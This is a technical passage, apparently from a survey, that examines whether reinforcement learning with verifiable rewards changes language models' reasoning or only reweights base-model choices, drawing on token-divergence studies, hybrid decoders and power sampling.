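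Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested ProRL v2 with far more samples, up to 8,192 per question, and a limit of about 32k tokens. On 3,404 questions, it solved 48 that its base model missed and failed on 175 that its base model solved. Lucky guesses by the base model probably explain some of the losses in mathematics, but they are unlikely to explain those in code. On version 5 of LiveCodeBench, with 2,048 samples per problem, the first ProRL model gained 10 problems and lost 21.

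## How many next-token choices RL changes

One test gives the base model and the RL model the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token at each position. This is more detailed than counting the problems each model solves.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on chat models. Llama-2-7b-chat answered 1,000 prompts by greedy decoding, and they checked how its base model ranked each token given the text before it. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and words from safety disclaimers.

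*The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same ranking to a model after GRPO and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions:

| Training | Base model ranks the token first | Second or third | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |

At 0.2%, a response of 1,000 tokens contains about two that the base model ranks below third.

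### Whose text the models read

The number of choices that differ depends on which model wrote the text. In the tournament problem, suppose the RL model uses the elimination argument while the base model adds up the rounds. If both models predict each next token of the RL model's response, their predictions differ at the words that introduce the argument. The base model probably predicts the rest well, because the argument has already begun. If they do the same with the base model's response, their predictions differ at about the same place, but the text then begins the sum 68 + 34 + 17, and the RL model probably predicts that the sum will continue.

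Either way, the change of strategy takes up only a position or two. But only the RL model's text contains the steps of the elimination argument, so that text is needed to check whether the base model gives any of those steps a low probability. The base model's text shows where the RL model would redirect responses that the base model writes. The divergences at single positions add up to D(RL‖base), the divergence between whole responses, only if the RL model wrote the text.

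Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the base and RL-trained models on the RL-trained model's responses to MATH-500 problems. In both directions, the divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, using responses written by the base model. About 8% of the tokens account for most of the disagreement between the two models, and the largest differences occur early in the responses. The 8% can't be attributed to RL, because Qwen3-8B has 13 times as many parameters as the base model.

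### Near-zero change at most positions

The most detailed measurements for RLVR are in *Sparse but Critical*, by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL models trained from it, a SimpleRL model trained with GRPO and another trained with DAPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that removes the drift penalty and raises the limit on each update from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. Each RL model wrote 32 responses to every AIME problem, and the team computed the RL model's and the base model's probabilities at every position of those responses.

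To compare the probabilities $P$ and $Q$ that two models give to the next token, the team used the *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence*. It measures how far each model is from their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The JS divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and at most log 2, or about 0.69. It doesn't depend on which model comes first, and it stays finite even if one model gives a token zero probability, which happens under top-p sampling. Four invented cases with two candidate tokens, A and B, show how it behaves:

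| Base model, A / B | RL model, A / B | Same token ranked first? | JS divergence | JS divergence with top-p 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 49% / 51% | no | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 75% / 25% | 25% / 75% | no | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 72% / 28% | 99% / 1% | yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| 97% / 3% | 55% / 45% | yes | 0.14 | 0.19 |

If RL lowers the probability of the base model's top-ranked token from 51% to 49%, another token can take its place, but the divergence between the two models' distributions is small. If RL lowers it from 97% to 55%, the divergence is large, but the top-ranked token stays the same. Counting the positions where the top-ranked tokens differ can therefore give quite a different answer from counting the positions where the divergence is high.

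The last column matters because the team sampled at top-p 0.7 and computed most of its divergences after the same truncation. If both models give the same token a probability of at least 70%, their truncated distributions are identical. This hides positions where RLVR only raised the probability of the base model's first choice, which is one form of reweighting. The team also estimated the divergences without truncation and still found them near zero at most positions.

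On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. Yet accuracy rose from about 8% for the base model to 45% with DAPO and 26% with SimpleRL. Divergence was highest on average near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops, but individual responses had spikes throughout. The token alone is a poor predictor of a spike. "The" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but in most places where it occurs, the base and RL-trained models' predictions are nearly the same.

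These shares are small, but at a few thousand tokens per response, the remaining 17% for DAPO could still be several hundred positions.

### Which tokens RL raises

The team then looked at positions with a divergence above 0.1. At about 30% of them, the RL model's top token was also the base model's top token, as in the last invented case. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of the high-divergence positions for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL. The team concludes that RLVR mostly moves probability among tokens that were already plausible.

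The conclusion fits these figures, but 5% is not negligible in a long response. If 3% of the positions in a 3,600-token DAPO response exceed the threshold, that is 108 positions. At about five of them, or 5%, the base model gives the RL model's first choice less than a 1% chance. The team acknowledges that these rare cases may matter for better reasoning, and it found more of them in the stronger models.

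### Supervised fine-tuning changes more

*Sparse but Critical* also includes a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained to imitate 42,000 responses from a DeepSeek-R1 dataset. This training changed the base model's token probabilities at many more positions than RL did, throughout the response, and more often raised the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the same contrast on Qwen3-14B-Base in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They used mathematics problems to train one model with GRPO and others to imitate correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B. The imitation model compared here learned from Qwen3-32B's shorter, "non-thinking" responses.

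| | GRPO | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model, MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence from the base model, IFEval (following instructions) | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 (base model: 60.4%) | 87.8% | 77.2% |

The GRPO model changed far less than the imitation model and improved more. In one example from Huan and colleagues, a word problem, 15 tokens in the GRPO model's response had a different rank under the base model, compared with 390 in the imitation model's. They don't give the response lengths, so part of the gap may be because the imitation model's response was longer.

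This partly provides a measurement missing from Yue and colleagues' distillation experiment: how unusual the distilled model's text is for its base model. But a model that imitates a teacher also picks up the teacher's wording. Many of the 390 tokens are words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", so not all of the larger change is new reasoning.

Averages can mislead here too. In a 1,000-token response, an average rank change of 0.98 could mean that nearly every token moved by one place, or that one token moved by 980 places and the rest didn't move. If the KL divergence of 0.084 is an average per token over the RL model's own text, it adds up to 84 nats over 1,000 tokens, much more than the 18.35 nats that corresponded to 93 million samples in the earlier example.

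### Swapping tokens in both directions

The Qwen Pilot Team built hybrids of the two models to test whether the changed positions matter. One model generates the response, but the other chooses the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold.

| Test and RL model | Base model writes, RL model supplies tokens | RL model writes, base model supplies tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2% → over 25%, with 38 tokens changed (3.9%) | 25.5% → under 8.3%, with 29 (5.0%) |
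| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2% → over 44%, with 280 (7.8%) | 44.8% → under 8.5%, with 173 (10.1%) |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3% → over 14%, with 13 (1.5%) | 12.7% → under 4%, with 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5% → over 33%, with 230 (6.5%) | 32% → under 4.5%, with 181 (9.9%) |

The counts are averages per response and leave out swaps in which both models chose the same token.

The hybrid's design partly explains the recovered accuracy. With a threshold of zero, the RL model would supply every token where the two models differ at all, so the hybrid would be the same as the RL model. With a small threshold, the base model supplies tokens only where the two nearly agree, so the hybrid should perform much like the RL model. The share of swapped tokens also depends on the threshold, which varied from 0.002 to 0.1 across model pairs and tests.

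A more informative version of the experiment allows only a fixed number of swaps, after which the model writing the response finishes it alone. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of RL tokens inserted into the base model's text, and even the first few had a measurable effect. This steady rise, which the design does not guarantee, suggests that the gain comes from many choices along the response rather than one decisive choice.

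Swaps at random positions, used as a control, raised accuracy only slowly. This control is weak, though, because the models agree at most positions, so the same number of random swaps changed far fewer tokens than the targeted swaps did.

How often the models diverge also depends on the text. On AIME 2024, between 7.6% and 8.3% of positions in the SimpleRL hybrids exceeded the threshold, counting swaps that changed nothing. In the SimpleRL model's own text, fewer than 2% of positions had more than a near-zero divergence. The team may have averaged the two figures differently, but text that two models take turns writing should reach more positions where their predictions differ.

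Most of the base tokens that ruined the RL model's responses were reasonable choices in themselves, and some were near-synonyms of the tokens they replaced. So a token can affect the result without reflecting a change of method.

### A match that had to happen

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* that RLVR selects among reasoning paths the base model already has and adds no new ability. They had each base model answer MATH-500 by greedy decoding and recorded which token the corresponding RL model ranked first at each position. One of the RL models was trained with PPO.

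| Model pair | RL model's first choice is the base model's second to fifth | Lower than fifth | Average base rank where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The average rank can't be lower than 2, because the models agree whenever the RL model picks the token that the base model ranks first. An average of 2.14 means that the RL model picked the base model's second choice in at least 86% of the disagreements. For the PPO model, the share is at least 61%.

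Akgül and colleagues write that they found no token outside the base model's top five, but in their table 0.01% to 0.12% of tokens are outside it. They also report that 1.0% to 4.1% of positions are re-ranked, and the upper figure matches the table only if it includes the 0.12%. That 0.12% is for the PPO model, where it amounts to one in 34 disagreements with the base model, or about one token in an 800-token response. Such tokens are rare, but a single one could begin a new argument.

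Their main evidence that these few positions cause the accuracy gain is an experiment in which the base model writes greedily, but the RL model's top token replaces the base model's wherever the two differ. The result matched the RL model's accuracy exactly on every pair. This was guaranteed, because the hybrid always writes the RL model's top token and so, given the same question, reproduces its greedy response. The same would happen if the base model could not do any mathematics, provided that the two models shared a vocabulary. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the base model already had the reasoning path. The hybrid decoder in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* avoids this problem by sampling from the base model wherever the two top tokens agree.

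The experiment could measure what share of the base model's token choices need replacing. Akgül and colleagues report that this share equals the 1.0% to 4.1% they found in their first measurement. But they took that measurement on the base model's responses, while the hybrid writes the RL model's responses, so there is no obvious reason for the two shares to be equal.

Two other tests don't have a guaranteed outcome. The first replaced the base model's choice at the same positions with a random token from the base model's top 20. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so the particular token matters. But the RL model's choice is usually the base model's second choice, which is usually much more likely than a random pick from the top 20. Always inserting the base model's second choice would have been a stronger control.

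The other test replaces the base model's token with the RL model's wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2 nats, whether or not the two disagree. This hybrid could fall short of the RL model because it keeps the base model's token at every low-entropy position, even where the models disagree. It still matched the RL model on the 7-billion-parameter GRPO pair, came close on the PPO pair and clearly beat the base model on the other two, while replacing 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. An entropy of 1.2 nats is roughly that of an even choice among 3.3 tokens. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so the rule skips it. The results are good evidence that most of the useful changes are at positions where the base model is uncertain, though the RL model still has to supply the tokens.

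Akgül and colleagues also trained models without RL. They sampled 20 responses per problem from the base model and kept 50 problems with both correct and incorrect responses. They then trained a small set of added weights to make the tokens of correct responses more likely and those of incorrect ones less likely, only at high-entropy positions. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.1% to 47.2%, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for two RL models trained from it.

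This supports their argument better than the exact match does. The base model wrote all the training responses, so the method had no new reasoning paths to learn from, yet it produced gains similar to RLVR's. But the comparison includes no model trained with DAPO, which produced by far the larger gain in the Qwen Pilot Team's measurements.

### When the base model was confident

The two studies differ on whether RLVR overrides choices the base model was confident about. Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's average entropy was 8 to 13 times higher at re-ranked positions than at unchanged ones, and they conclude that RL changes choices exactly where the base model is unsure. In *Sparse but Critical*, the SimpleRL model fits this pattern, but the DAPO model also changed many choices at low-entropy positions.

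Akgül and colleagues' results don't rule this out for their own models, because a high average can include some confident positions. They also used text written by the base model and counted only changes in the top-ranked token, whereas the Qwen team used text written by the RL-trained model and compared whole distributions. But the training method probably explains much of the difference. If every update used the full allowance, RLVR would need 22 updates to raise a token's probability from 1% to 50% at a factor of 1.2 per update, and 16 at a factor of 1.28.

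The Qwen team's study supports this with two DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B that differed only in the limit. At 1.28, the base model had been confident at more of the high-divergence positions, and the RL model more often favored a token with very low probability under the base model. At 1.2, fewer positions changed, and the base model had been unsure at most of them. So the claim that RLVR changes only the choices the base model was unsure about holds fairly well for the GRPO models in both studies, but not for DAPO.

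### Finding the forks

Comparing the models one token at a time can reveal divergences that perplexity hides by averaging, because a token with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model stands out in a list of token probabilities.

The JS divergence is good at locating such a fork but poor at measuring how unlikely the RL model's choice was under the base model. If the RL model always writes a token to which the base model gives a probability of 5%, the JS divergence is 0.59. If the base model gives the token a probability of one in a million, the JS divergence is only 0.69, although the token is 50,000 times less likely. The KL divergence rises from 3.0 to 13.8 between the same two cases.

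The base model's probability for a token is therefore more useful than the divergence for judging what the base model could already do, and DAPO's tokens with a base probability below 1% matter most. A token with a probability of 0.9% would probably appear within a few hundred samples, but a one-in-a-million token would not. Even when a token is extremely unlikely, the base model may still be able to reach the same argument through another word, as the retrained Olmo model did with "Chicken".

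## Lending the RL model's choices to the base model

An RL model mostly writes tokens that its base model also ranks highly. If good reasoning paths are already likely under the base model, a sampling method that favours likely responses should find them without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea.

### Raising whole responses to a power

Their method, *power sampling*, draws responses from the base model's distribution after raising the probability of every complete response to a power α:

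$$\pi_\alpha(Y\mid x)=\frac{P_{\text{base}}(Y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{Y'}P_{\text{base}}(Y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

Karan and Du use α = 4, so a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no checker or reference answers.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely tokens, but it acts on one position at a time, regardless of what can follow. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with responses of two tokens, each either a or b. The first token is a 60% of the time. After a, the next token is a 90% of the time, and after b, a and b are equally likely.

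| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Temperature 1/2 | 68.4% | 0.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 77.7% | 1.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

The power distribution gives less probability to responses that begin with b, because neither way of continuing from b is likely.

Power sampling is also closely related to RLVR. Under the usual drift penalty, the ideal RL model multiplies the base probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that this gives the power distribution when the reward is β(α − 1) times the response's log-probability under the base model. Power sampling therefore replaces the correctness reward with a reward for likely responses, so it can help only to the extent that likely responses are also correct.

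### Rewriting a response step by step

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses in the formula. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25. The sampler then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model write everything after that position again, and keeps the new version $Y'$ instead of the old one $Y$ with probability

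$$\min\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{P_{\text{base}}(Y'\mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(Y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{Q(Y)}{Q(Y')}\right\}$$

Here $Q$ is the chance that the low-temperature model writes the part that differs. After ten attempts the model adds the next block, and the process repeats.

In the two-token example, with α = 2 and rewrites at temperature 1/2, replacing ba with aa gives an acceptance ratio of (0.54/0.20)² × 0.154/0.684 = 1.64, so the sampler always keeps the rewrite. Replacing aa with ba gives 0.61, so it keeps that rewrite 61% of the time. With enough attempts, the responses would follow the power distribution exactly. Ten attempts per block only approximate it, and on MATH-500 they already use about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

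### Close to GRPO on MATH-500

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO models trained from the same starting points:

| MATH-500 accuracy | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

GRPO hardly improved Phi-3.5-mini, which Microsoft had already instruction-tuned, so its results provide little evidence about RLVR. On the two Qwen models, power sampling recovered 86% to 87% of GRPO's gain, but lowering the temperature alone achieved most of this. Power sampling recovered 61% and 70% of the gain that remained after lowering the temperature. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it also beat both Qwen GRPO models, whose RL training had covered only mathematics.

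Karan and Du also measured how likely each method's MATH-500 responses were under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged per token. The GRPO responses were the most likely, more likely even than those from power sampling. This result, from 500 problems, agrees with the low perplexities that Yue and colleagues found on two.

### No consistent gain on AIME

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* tests power sampling and several other interventions on one base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The RL model was trained directly from this base model with GRPO on the DAPO-Math-17k problem set. The evaluation used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses per problem at temperature 0.6 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RLVR raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the paper reports how much of this gain each intervention recovers.

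Power sampling, with Karan and Du's settings of α = 4, 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, beat ordinary sampling in only one of four comparisons. In that one, greedy decoding did about as well:

| AIME pass@1 | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
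| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling also produced more broken responses. The share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is likely because the sampler compares partial responses of the same length. A model stuck in a loop predicts each token almost perfectly, so a block of repetition is much more probable than a block of new reasoning. The sampler was also less thorough than in the original experiment, because it made the same ten attempts on blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192.

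On MATH-500, power sampling helped, but it recovered only 18%, 19% and 27% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Much of the difference from Karan and Du's 86% to 87% comes from the baseline. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling* (which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper), ran Karan and Du's sampler on Qwen3-8B-Base and got 79.5%, close to the Meituan team's 78.5%. But Zhou and colleagues' ordinary sampling scored 58.5% at temperature 1, while the Meituan team's scored 76.0% at temperature 0.6. Measured from 58.5%, the Meituan team's power sampling would have recovered about two thirds of the gain.

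The remaining gap to the RL model doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. It was 10 to 11 points for the three Meituan pairs and under 4 points for Karan and Du's Qwen models, so the RL runs that power sampling nearly matched may have been weaker.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

The team next tested a *hybrid decoder*, which runs both models on the same text. Where they rank the same token first, the base model samples the next token at temperature 0.6. At a *disagreement position*, where they rank different tokens first, the decoder outputs the RL model's top-ranked token. Earlier token swaps had already recovered most of an RL model's accuracy, so the team used the hybrid mainly for comparison with simpler interventions.

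The hybrid reached 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the RL gain (95% confidence interval, 77% to 109%). On MATH-500 it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain across the three model pairs. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens on AIME, or roughly 250 per response. These tokens also affected much of the rest of the response, since the base model continued from each one. Hybrid responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248.

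### One opening word

The RL model usually starts its responses with "Alright, I", and all 1,920 hybrid responses start with "Alright". In one condition, the team forced the base model to start with "Alright" and then let it continue alone. In another, the team used the RL model to locate the disagreement positions after the same opening, but the decoder wrote the base model's first choice at those positions.

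| Condition (120 AIME problems) | pass@1 | Share of RL gain | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0 | 30.0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| Starts with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% | 35.0% |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice at disagreement positions | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid decoder | 18.4% | 90.5% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

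The 35% figure is rough. Adding the next word of the RL model's opening halved the gain, and the base model's own pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In 43% of the hybrid responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which seems to be left over from the chat format rather than the start of an answer.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect for the same word. Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as their RL model's. With that opening, the base model also matched the RL model on AIME 2024. Their base model was larger, their responses could run to almost 32,000 tokens, and their RL model had trained for only 300 steps on easier problems. An opening word can produce most of the gain from a short RL run but a smaller part of the gain from a longer one.

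In the Meituan experiment, the RL model's later choices added 5.2 points on top of the opening (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half of the whole RL gain. Using the base model's first choice at the same positions added only 1.5 points. So the benefit comes mainly from which token the RL model chooses, rather than from settling on one token where the base model would otherwise have sampled at random.

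### Inserting "Wait" by rule

RL models often write "Wait" before they check or correct a step. The RL model in this study used the word about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. The team tried to reproduce this in the base model with fixed rules. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a section header right after a formula, where the two models' choices often differed. A similar rule forced "Re", the beginning of words like "Re-examining".

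The rules made the base model worse. Its pass@1 fell from 10.0% to 4.5% with the "Wait" rule, 4.3% with the "Re" rule and 2.3% with both. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it lowered accuracy to about 8.5%, a drop within the variation between runs. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the RL model writes "Wait" about that many times. Responses that were already failing may have triggered the rule more often, so this result probably overstates the harm from the insertions.

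Where a word is inserted seems to matter as much as which word it is. Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at different points in Olmo-3-7B's responses. Inserting it at the first or second paragraph raised MATH-500 accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

Words that look like reflection are also a small part of what the RL model contributes. The Meituan team examined 38 successful hybrid responses to the 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary wording changes, and only 2.6% were opening words, pauses or "Re".

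One of those few pauses, on Problem 4 of AIME 2025, shows how a well-placed pause can help. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, so the solutions form two families, with 67 and 51 pairs. Both families contain (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. In 16 attempts, the base model never gave 117, but it gave 118 twice.

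One hybrid response had just reached a total of 118. The base model's first choice was to start a new section, while the RL model's was "Wait". The response continued with a check, written mostly by the base model, for overlap between the two families. This showed that (0, 0) was in both, which reduced the total to 117.

On a geometry problem from AIME 2024, "Wait" didn't help. A hybrid response had placed the diagonals of a rhombus along the coordinate axes. After "Wait", it correctly questioned that assumption but kept it anyway and gave a wrong answer.

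### The hybrid at 256 samples

The hybrid also keeps much of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. With more samples, this variety may have helped the hybrid solve more problems:

| AIME, Qwen3-4B | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
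| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

At 256 samples, the hybrid leads the RL model by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the base model by 5.9 points, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the two may be equal. The team also mixed whole responses, using the RL model for 92% of them and the base model for the rest. This mixture matched the hybrid's pass@1 but solved only 61.5% of the problems at 256 samples, so mixing whole responses doesn't reproduce the full benefit of combining the models within a response.

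The hybrid's lead is less impressive because lucky guesses could account for some of it. A set of 256 blind guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one 23% of the time. The hybrid also gave more distinct answers per problem than the RL model (8.8 against 8.0 in 16 responses), so it had more chances to guess correctly.

The comparison also gives the two methods the same number of attempts but not the same amount of computation. Generating a hybrid response means running two models over almost twice as many tokens as a base response has, so 256 hybrid responses take about as much computation as 980 base responses. The base model's score rose by 9 points between 128 and 256 samples. If doubling again to 512 samples raised it by two thirds as much, the base model would match the hybrid with about half the computation.

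### Why both sides can cite this

Someone who thinks RLVR brings out existing abilities can point to the 96% of tokens that the base model wrote. Given a few hints, it carried out the algebra, the case checks and the corrections, and its responses grew as long as the RL model's. It also needed help mostly where its own next-token probabilities showed that it was unsure.

Someone who thinks RLVR adds something can answer that the base model could not supply those hints. Sharpening its distribution, always picking its top-ranked token, starting with the right word and imitating the RL model's pauses all left a large part of the gain unexplained. The 96% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both models rank the same token first at those positions, so the RL model would mostly have written the same text.

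Both readings can be true if the RL model's choices, like the agent steps that Zhu and colleagues measured, are individually plausible under the base model but rarely occur together. Suppose that a solution depends on ten decisions and that the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. Each correct choice would seem plausible in a token-by-token comparison. But the base model would make all ten in only about one response in 170,000, so it would rarely solve the problem unless it could reach the answer another way.

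The team says their results don't show that RL creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model. The hybrid mixes two models, and a limited number of samples can't reveal every path a model can write. They conclude, more narrowly, that the number of problems an RL model solves by itself understates the value of its token choices.

### Later work on power sampling

Newer samplers are faster and somewhat more accurate. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial responses at once, dropping the unlikely ones and copying the likely ones. It runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's method at similar accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a more than tenfold speedup with a token-by-token approximation.

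Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Sample Where You Struggle*) and Zhou and colleagues keep the rewriting steps but concentrate them where the base model is uncertain, instead of choosing positions at random. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which are newer than the model, Zhou and colleagues' version raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 4.8% to 13.1%, compared with 9.5% for random positions and 6.4% for low temperature alone. Only the gain over 4.8% was statistically significant, and on Qwen3-8B-Base none of the differences were. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a gain on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 8.3% at low temperature to 13.3%, but none for Phi-3.5-mini. So power sampling can help on AIME with some models, and the Meituan result does not always hold.

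Talwar and colleagues question whether the power distribution is responsible for the gains. They found that practical samplers never get close to it. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial responses, nearly all the weight fell on about eight of them within 64 tokens. A cruder method, which every 64 tokens copies the four most likely of 16 partial responses and drops the rest, scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

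They then trained models to match the power distribution closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved to 78.4%, three points above low-temperature sampling, but the base version began giving responses that were far too short. To see why, suppose a base model gives a bare guess of a few tokens once in 10,000 responses and otherwise writes solutions of 400 tokens, each with a probability of at most 2 in 10³². At α = 4, the guess has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, while all the full solutions together have at most 8 × 10⁻⁹⁶. So the idea that the base model's most likely responses are its good ones is false if taken literally. The samplers seem to work because they search among partial solutions and never reach the power distribution, their stated target.

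Favouring likely responses can also reduce accuracy when several samples vote on an answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of such votes in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose that three correct responses have a probability of 10% each, one wrong response has 15%, and the other 55% is spread thinly over many different wrong answers. The correct answer would win a large vote by 30% to 15%. Power sampling at α = 4 raises the correct answer's share to 37%, but it raises the single wrong response's share to 63%, so the wrong answer wins. Power sampling favours a correct answer only if some individual path to it is likely, whereas RLVR rewards every path to it that the model samples.

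The best evidence for the sharpening view comes from Potraghloo and colleagues, who train a model towards its own power distribution without using any correct answers. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, this raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 7.1% to 14.2%, 5.4 points above a GRPO run of the same length. But the GRPO run was very small, with 300 steps of two questions each, and on 39% of those questions all 16 answers earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The 7.1% starting score is also low compared with *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where Qwen3-8B-Base solved 20% to 21% of the same problems at temperature 0.6 with a longer token limit, and the RL model solved 26% to 27%.

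## Comparing solution strategies instead of wording

Perplexity and next-token comparisons depend on wording, and comparing which problems each model solves leaves out how it solves them. Grouping responses by strategy avoids both limitations but requires a reliable way to decide which responses share a strategy.

### Deciding what counts as the same strategy

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, treat two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry), set the problem up differently, or take different viewpoints (coordinates or classical geometry). Seventeen annotators applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 64.

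Automatic measures of wording did badly on the same pairs. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text even when their methods differ, because they restate the same conditions and set up the same quantities. By these measures, a solution rewritten in different notation was also less similar to the original than a solution that used a different method.

The language model GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 68 of the 80 pairs. It mislabeled two of the 64 undisputed pairs and ten of the 16 pairs on which the annotators had disagreed. A language model can therefore label clear cases well, but it did no better than a coin toss on borderline cases.

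Other errors can make one strategy look like two. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns each solution into a vector and groups nearby vectors. Its recall on held-out human labels was 0.84, meaning it separated about 16% of the pairs that belonged together.

How finely to label strategies is also a choice. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs its judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct. In *Poly-EPO* (2026), the judge also considers the techniques used at key intermediate steps. Finer labels divide solutions into more strategies, so more strategies seem new after RLVR.

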